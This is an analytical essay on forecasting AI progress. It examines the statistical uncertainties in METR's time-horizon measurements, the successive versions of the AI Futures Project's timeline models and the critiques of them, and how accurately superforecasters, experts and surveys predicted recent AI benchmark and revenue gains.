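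| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date, doubling every 7 months | Date, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 6.5 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | November 2028 | June 2027 |
| 20 h 25 min | 3.0 | August 2027 | October 2026 |

The earliest of these dates has already passed, and the best public models in METR's November update reached only 27 hours, so that combination gave too early a date. The table also somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a regression line uses many AIs and the errors in their separate horizons partly cancel out.

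### What METR's own researchers doubt

METR gets its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and measures how widely the estimates vary. The intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they widened as AIs approached the limits of the tasks. Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR says version 1.1 gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

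Two of Barry's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 show how fragile a horizon can be near that limit. In the first, Barry changed the data so that the AI passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to offset this.

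In the second check, Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely from excluding a handful of machine-learning research problems on which this AI did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times are also unreliable. Experts estimated 29% of them instead of timing people, and the share is much higher among long tasks. In a comment on a reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR said people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks in version 1.1. Barry found that about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks will therefore look longest because experts overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the AIs that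 pass them. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

Other errors point the opposite way. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, although an engineer giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and horizons rose by 28–47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

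In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa lists limits that better statistics would not remove. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about 19 to 24 months of progress even at the faster rate. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and an AI's chance of success, and Kwa still doesn't know why. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, fitting a logistic curve can't produce a horizon.

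METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. AIs did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and a follow-up found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

Kwa thinks this gap is hard to close. AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade, and they train heavily on such tasks. To make an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overstate the AIs' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. In November, Epoch AI avoided automatic grading by testing six models on tasks from its own operations. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch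 AI expects of employees. Two of the six led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

Even an accurate horizon would be hard to convert into an estimate of how much AI would speed up research. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at such success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure.

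### Why the slope is firmer than the horizons

After listing all this, Kwa still stood by the original paper's finding that horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, and by its extrapolation of that trend to a 167-hour horizon, which gave a date of 2030. He thought these two results mattered much more than the exact horizon of any one AI.

The slope deserves more trust because it doesn't change if METR overestimates every horizon by the same factor, since every point on the logarithmic plot moves up by the same distance. ErnestScribbler tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

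Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. Suppose METR has the short tasks right, but the longest ones take people half as long as it thinks. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. The mistake adds one false doubling, which over that whole range makes the true doubling time only about 8% longer than the measured one. But the rise from about one hour in March 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is only 3.6 doublings. If one of those is false, the true doubling time over that period is nearly 40% longer than the measured one.

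Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham told him that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks lack measured times. ErnestScribbler identified a related bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the measured doubling time would be too long.

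So Kwa's confidence in the slope applies best to the slope over many years, but forecasters now mostly use the recent one. Kwa wrote in the same note that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. That is a doubling every three and a half months, about twice as fast as the trend he was defending.

### Four curves through the same data

A straight line is only one way to continue the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed version 1.1 with a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The reanalysis let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR's own method treats them as equally hard.

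The post's author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The first was a straight line on the logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. The second was a quadratic curve that bends upward, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The third was a power law, which can bend either way but bent upward when fitted to this data. The last was an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals, which the author says are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

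| Shape of growth | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

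The post considers 125 years as one possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The one-month dates are later than the earlier example would suggest, given the post's doubling time of 4.3 months. They would make more sense if the post counts a month as 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours.

The choice of curve matters less when the threshold is near. The exponential and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon only ten months apart, and their intervals overlap. At a 125-year horizon the gap is two and a half years, more than any of Barry's corrections to a single horizon could produce, and if the S-curve is right, there is no date at all. An exponential fit can therefore be good enough for a forecast one or two years ahead but a poor guide to anything that needs a horizon of decades.

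METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than growth by a constant number of minutes a year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But it concedes that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would then produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. That is a reason not to try to estimate the ceiling, but growth could still level off.

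In reply to the reanalysis, Kwa said that METR has data going back to GPT-2 and guessed that an exponential or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis's author refitted the curves to all the data and still found that they fit about equally well. He or she also doubted that the early models were worth including, because the trend has a visible kink about where the version 1.1 data begin.

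One argument for an upward bend doesn't depend on curve-fitting. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. For AI to reach that point, the doublings must eventually get shorter and shorter. Kwa accepts this but says there is little data on how sharply growth would bend. The reanalysis supports him. Its author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data barely changed the author's starting guess of that date.

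The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because a few unusually hard tasks lower an AI's success rate on randomly chosen tasks more than unusually easy ones raise it. This claim is much less secure. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent AIs that were about twice as long as METR's. One likely cause of the disagreement is that the post treats expert estimates like measured times, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. If the post is right, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves 11 to 20 months later, depending on the shape of the curve.

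### The November 2026 update

By mid-2026 version 1.1 was running out of hard tasks. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, and the November update added harder tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that some of these would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

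A working month is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months from November 2026, AI would reach a working month in about September 2027. If they double every seven months, it would do so in mid-2028. These dates are about nine months apart, compared with 17 months in the calculation from Claude Opus 4.5, because fewer doublings remain. Even with the new tasks, the top of the scale is likely to keep depending on estimates of human times, because the longer a task is, the harder it is to find several skilled people who will do it under timed conditions.

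The update also tested work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse there than at coding. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed METR's move to more creative tests, was not surprised. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm.

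Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a forecaster needs to know how fast. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, the gap widens, as in Naam's comparison, and the coding trend gives the wrong slope for AI research as a whole. The evaluation-design test can't yet show whether that is happening. Without any successes, it can show only that models are below some level, and forecasters have no 50% point to plot or trend to extend.

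## Do the larger models built on these trends escape their weaknesses?

A straight line through METR's time horizons leaves out several things that forecasters expect to matter. Growth in computing power may slow when chips, energy or money run short. AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before. The AI Futures Project has built models that account for all three, and has revised them several times since April 2025.

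### The model behind *AI 2027*

The first model was published with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a slightly more demanding standard than the later Automated Coder.

The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose a threshold. Eli Lifland chose ten years, while a colleague chose a month and a half.

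Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, so the time for n doublings is:

**months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1**

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever its initial value. The table shows the formula's results for the two thresholds, counting a month as 167 working hours and leaving out any speedup from AI-assisted research.

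| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast by 28 months on the straight line but only eight on the curve. The curve therefore makes the unknown threshold matter less, but its forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the team chose without giving a reason or a range. Reaching the ten-year threshold takes 37 months at 10%, 51 months at 5%, and 28 months at 15%.

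A Reddit user tested the curve by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model still put the most likely date in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replied in December 2025 that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the code treated the two inputs as independent, so changing only one gave absurd results.

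The team argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. They also argued that long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal, a computational physicist, doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples, and there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

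The team's third argument for superexponential growth actually counted against it. The argument was that AI companies now release models sooner after training them. If companies took longer to release older models, true progress has been slower than the release dates suggest. The team withdrew the argument, but by December it thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

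The data couldn't settle the matter because METR had measured only 11 models, while titotal counted at least nine parameters in the full time-horizon method. To show the problem, titotal fitted two upward-bending curves with three parameters each. They matched the past data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

### What titotal found in the code

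The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, and that this factor would rise as AI improved. In Lifland's version, it reached 8.5 with the superhuman coder. titotal applied the formula to past years and found that it implied progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The formula also let the factor fall below one in earlier years, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down.

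The team traced the problem to a bug, and fixing it made the median forecast nine months later. METR's statistical correction of March 2026 shifted a straight-line forecast by at most five or six weeks. Both mistakes were ordinary, but the one in the larger model distorted the forecast far more because it affected a feedback loop.

After the fix, the superexponential version matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential version matched them worse. The team admitted that the good match was luck, because it hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing.

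titotal's other main finding concerned the second method, which the team preferred. According to the write-up, this method started by fitting an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The fit depended on a guessed maximum score of 2.0, a third above the team's estimate for the best human. When titotal let the data choose the maximum, the curve showed AI already close to it. Lifland replied that such a low maximum made no sense, since METR's reference solutions score twice as high.

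The choice did not affect the simulations, because the code used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in by hand instead of the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland defended adjusting a fit by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear. Readers would have thought the date came from the benchmark data, when it was mostly a personal estimate.

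A graph the team had shared widely had a similar problem. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. Lifland plotted real simulation runs beside the curve and agreed that it didn't represent them.

The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting everything the two had raised, along with a few small fixes of the team's own, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. As the team pointed out, 30% is still substantial, so the story's date remained possible. But the median moved 27 months without any new evidence about AI, which means the original mostly reflected how the team had built the model.

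### The December 2025 rebuild

The team replaced the model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages, and in the first, AI takes over coding. The new model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then projects when a developer will have that much.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

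A feedback loop runs through all three stages. Better AI writes code faster, so researchers can set up more experiments. These experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and make the next AI more capable. Computing power limits the loop, because experiments need chips as well as code. Once AI has taken over coding, further progress depends mostly on research taste. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until developers get more chips.

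The rebuilt model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model's. The team said the main reason was its new treatment of AI-assisted research, which gives smaller speedups before full automation. It said the modelling changes had affected its views more than all the new evidence about AI. It also said that data supported only some of the model's inputs and the rest were intuitive guesses.

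Lifland then adjusted the result by hand, moving his version of the model's date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and thought events had supported it. But by November 2026 he expected an AI even more capable than the Automated Coder in 2027, so this time the adjustment seems to have gone in the wrong direction.

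As in the old model, each doubling of the time horizon can take less than the last, but the new model measures this in effective compute instead of months. Each doubling takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. When d is 1, growth is exponential. When d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after 1/(1 − d) times as many orders of magnitude as the next doubling takes.

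Lifland tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding, without looking at how his answers would change the forecast. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks gave 0.93, while comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. An infinite horizon is about 14 times as far away as the next doubling if d is 0.93, and about three times as far if d is 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

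The assumed size of the possible bend in the trend can move the Automated Coder's date by about two decades, a much wider range than forecasters get by choosing between METR's fast and slow doubling times. Kwa criticises this sensitivity in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The larger model's team had added structure partly to handle the bend, but they still had to guess its size.

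### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa wrote that note in February 2026 to present a smaller alternative. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine d, so he left them out. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours. Its main equation gives the speed at which software efficiency, S, improves:

**speed of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

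L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when f is 50% and a hundred times as many when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The fraction f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, which completes the feedback loop.

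Kwa deliberately built his model on cautious assumptions: AI never automates all research tasks, time horizons don't grow superexponentially, and research taste isn't a separate skill. The model still gave a median of 2032 for 99% automation. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The agreement with the larger model is some evidence that most of its 33 parameters aren't needed for a rough date. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, since AI did so little AI research before 2025.

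The difficulty of the threshold also remains, in the steepness of the S-curve. Kwa's range for steepness implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, the lower figure would take less than three years to reach and the higher one more than seven, before any feedback. Steepness and β also mattered most in Kwa's own sensitivity analysis.

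### Coding uplift as an anchor

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project shared much of Kwa's doubt about time horizons, so it added two other ways to set the required effective compute, based on coding uplift and revenue. It gave uplift the most weight.

Lifland and colleagues also published a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder needs 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

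**log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time, using figures that the team itself discussed.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
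| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The largest uncertainty is instead today's uplift. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. On the scale that the method extrapolates, 4 is 75 times as large as 1.04, a gap of more than six doublings.

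The growth rate comes mostly from the same surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues who felt progress was slower. The growth rate is unaffected if employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, but if their enthusiasm is growing, the true doubling time is longer.

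The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The team had to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. It also assumed that revenue growth would slow to five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

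For Kokotajlo, the full model with all three anchors gave a date about five months earlier than the three-input version. The anchors' close agreement had raised his confidence, but they all feed into the same model and share its projections of computing power and its feedback from AI-assisted research, so they could agree even if those shared parts were wrong. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his own inputs.

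Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland still differed widely in their final forecasts for the Automated Coder. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 respectively, and they were 90% confident it would exist by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. These dates include adjustments by hand, but forty years is a large gap between people working from one model.

### The failure in November 2026

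Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speedup from these two figures. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, that speedup had less than a 4% chance.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity, because computing power limits what extra labour can achieve. By Kwa's equation, researchers would have to get about 4.6 times as much done, even with α at 0.35, the highest value he allowed. For that, AI would have to do 78% of their tasks. Kwa had assumed 25–50% for January 2026. His smaller model could reach 78% by November only with its inputs close to their fastest values, so it would probably have missed the acceleration too.

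The December 2025 rebuild had pushed dates back mainly by assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR's estimate suggests the team had set that speedup too low. By the team's reckoning, the speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. This doesn't vindicate the original model, which had a bug in that calculation. But after the team fixed the bug and thought much harder about the feedback loop, its new model was further from METR's estimate.

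The size of the failure depends on METR's figure, which is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.2. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share. Other measurements also point to slower progress. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies time horizons 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work. The ratio for estimates based on METR's chart is 33, so the more elaborate forecast was further off by this measure.

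Lifland and colleagues responded with several simple extrapolations and a "filtered" version of their existing model. They ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that produced a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. All the methods below forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
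| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further acceleration from AI and partly because the surviving runs usually start with better research taste. Fewer than one in 25 runs from Kokotajlo's distribution would have passed the test, so the forecast depends on runs that the team had considered improbable. Filtering should help if the model failed because its inputs were wrong, but if its equations were wrong, filtering just selects the inputs that best compensate for the error. The team looked for the cause of the failure but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

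Adding a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the filtered forecast later. The two measurements, six months apart, implied slower growth than in most runs that matched only the November figure. The large model's growth rate now came from two recent data points, much as it would in a simple extrapolation.

Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the evidence had been visible for months in what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their progress. If he is right, the August model was slow partly because of the inputs its authors chose, a problem that better equations wouldn't have fixed.

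The added structure had some benefits. It let titotal find a specific bug, and it produced a forecast of how much AI would be speeding up research in November 2026, which METR's estimate could contradict. Extending a straight line through time horizons gives no such forecast. The larger model can also forecast what happens after AI takes over AI research, when the feedback loop should make past trends a poor guide.

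METR's estimate is less informative about that later period. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Such acceleration depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain it without more computing power. Tadepalli adds that an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. The December model's developers say it converted research ability into general ability only "very roughly". In November they nevertheless gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

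## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

The acceleration that caught the AI Futures Project off guard in November 2026 was one of many recent surprises, most of which came from AI improving faster than people had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best measured records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who heard them promise something in six months, and expected it in six to 18, would have done pretty well.

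This record doesn't by itself count against extrapolation, because many of these forecasters weren't extrapolating. Some continued a trend, some judged how hard a task looked, and many did a bit of both. A survey median doesn't show which methods they used, so it helps to look at any reasons they gave.

### Forecasts made by judgement

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

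| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, for example, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters seem to have had a particular problem with AI. This may be because they habitually expect little change, which works badly on AI benchmarks but well on questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The tournament had many such questions, which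 is part of the reason individual forecasters couldn't beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who expected it. Forecasters could not have extrapolated from a trend in the usual way, because there were no earlier solutions of this kind.

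The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

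Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's old long-run rate, and METR had already published evidence of a faster one. The experts didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, so their two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take well over two years. Some panelists may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but the data available in April showed no sign of it.

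The range of forecasts on the panel didn't help much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard competitive programming problems. According to Todd's figures, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

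### Forecasts that leaned on trends

A survey of people closer to the AI safety field produced more accurate forecasts. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI reviewed their answers a year later. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

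| Benchmark | Best score before | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 41% |

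Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. Forecasting was easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* show that 275 of 413 ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. By then, o3 had already achieved more than half of the year's eventual rise on FrontierMath and nearly two thirds of the rise on SWE-bench Verified. METR's RE-Bench result is also slightly uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher.

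A few dozen respondents explained their answers, which gives some evidence about which forecasting methods worked. On RE-Bench, people whose forecasts were near the median, which was about right, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast much lower scores gave little reasoning. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI thinks one main cause was that people didn't extrapolate. They wrote that the benchmark looked hard, without explaining how this led to their number. They also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking. The samples are small, and the link between method and accuracy is Epoch AI's guess, but this evidence favours extrapolating from past trends.

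Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast, about 3.4-fold, to the correct baseline gives $22 billion, so the old baseline explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from growth rising to 4.8-fold.

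Forecasters who assumed the trend would continue therefore did well except where it sped up, and there their forecasts were too low. Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

### Splitting the difference between two slopes

Todd takes trends seriously, but his own forecasts of AI progress were still much too slow. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI scored more than twice that by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were above the panel's average. AI Digest respondents, forecasting eight months earlier, had expected a higher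 FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two, which was too low because the faster rate held. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who instead adds two points to 10% and predicts 12% will be far too low. This pattern breaks down near 100% because scores can't go any higher. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved.

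Many others made the first mistake. The expert panel's median forecasts implied a return to the old doubling time, whatever the panelists' reasoning was. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicted a return to a slower pace, which could still happen in 2027.

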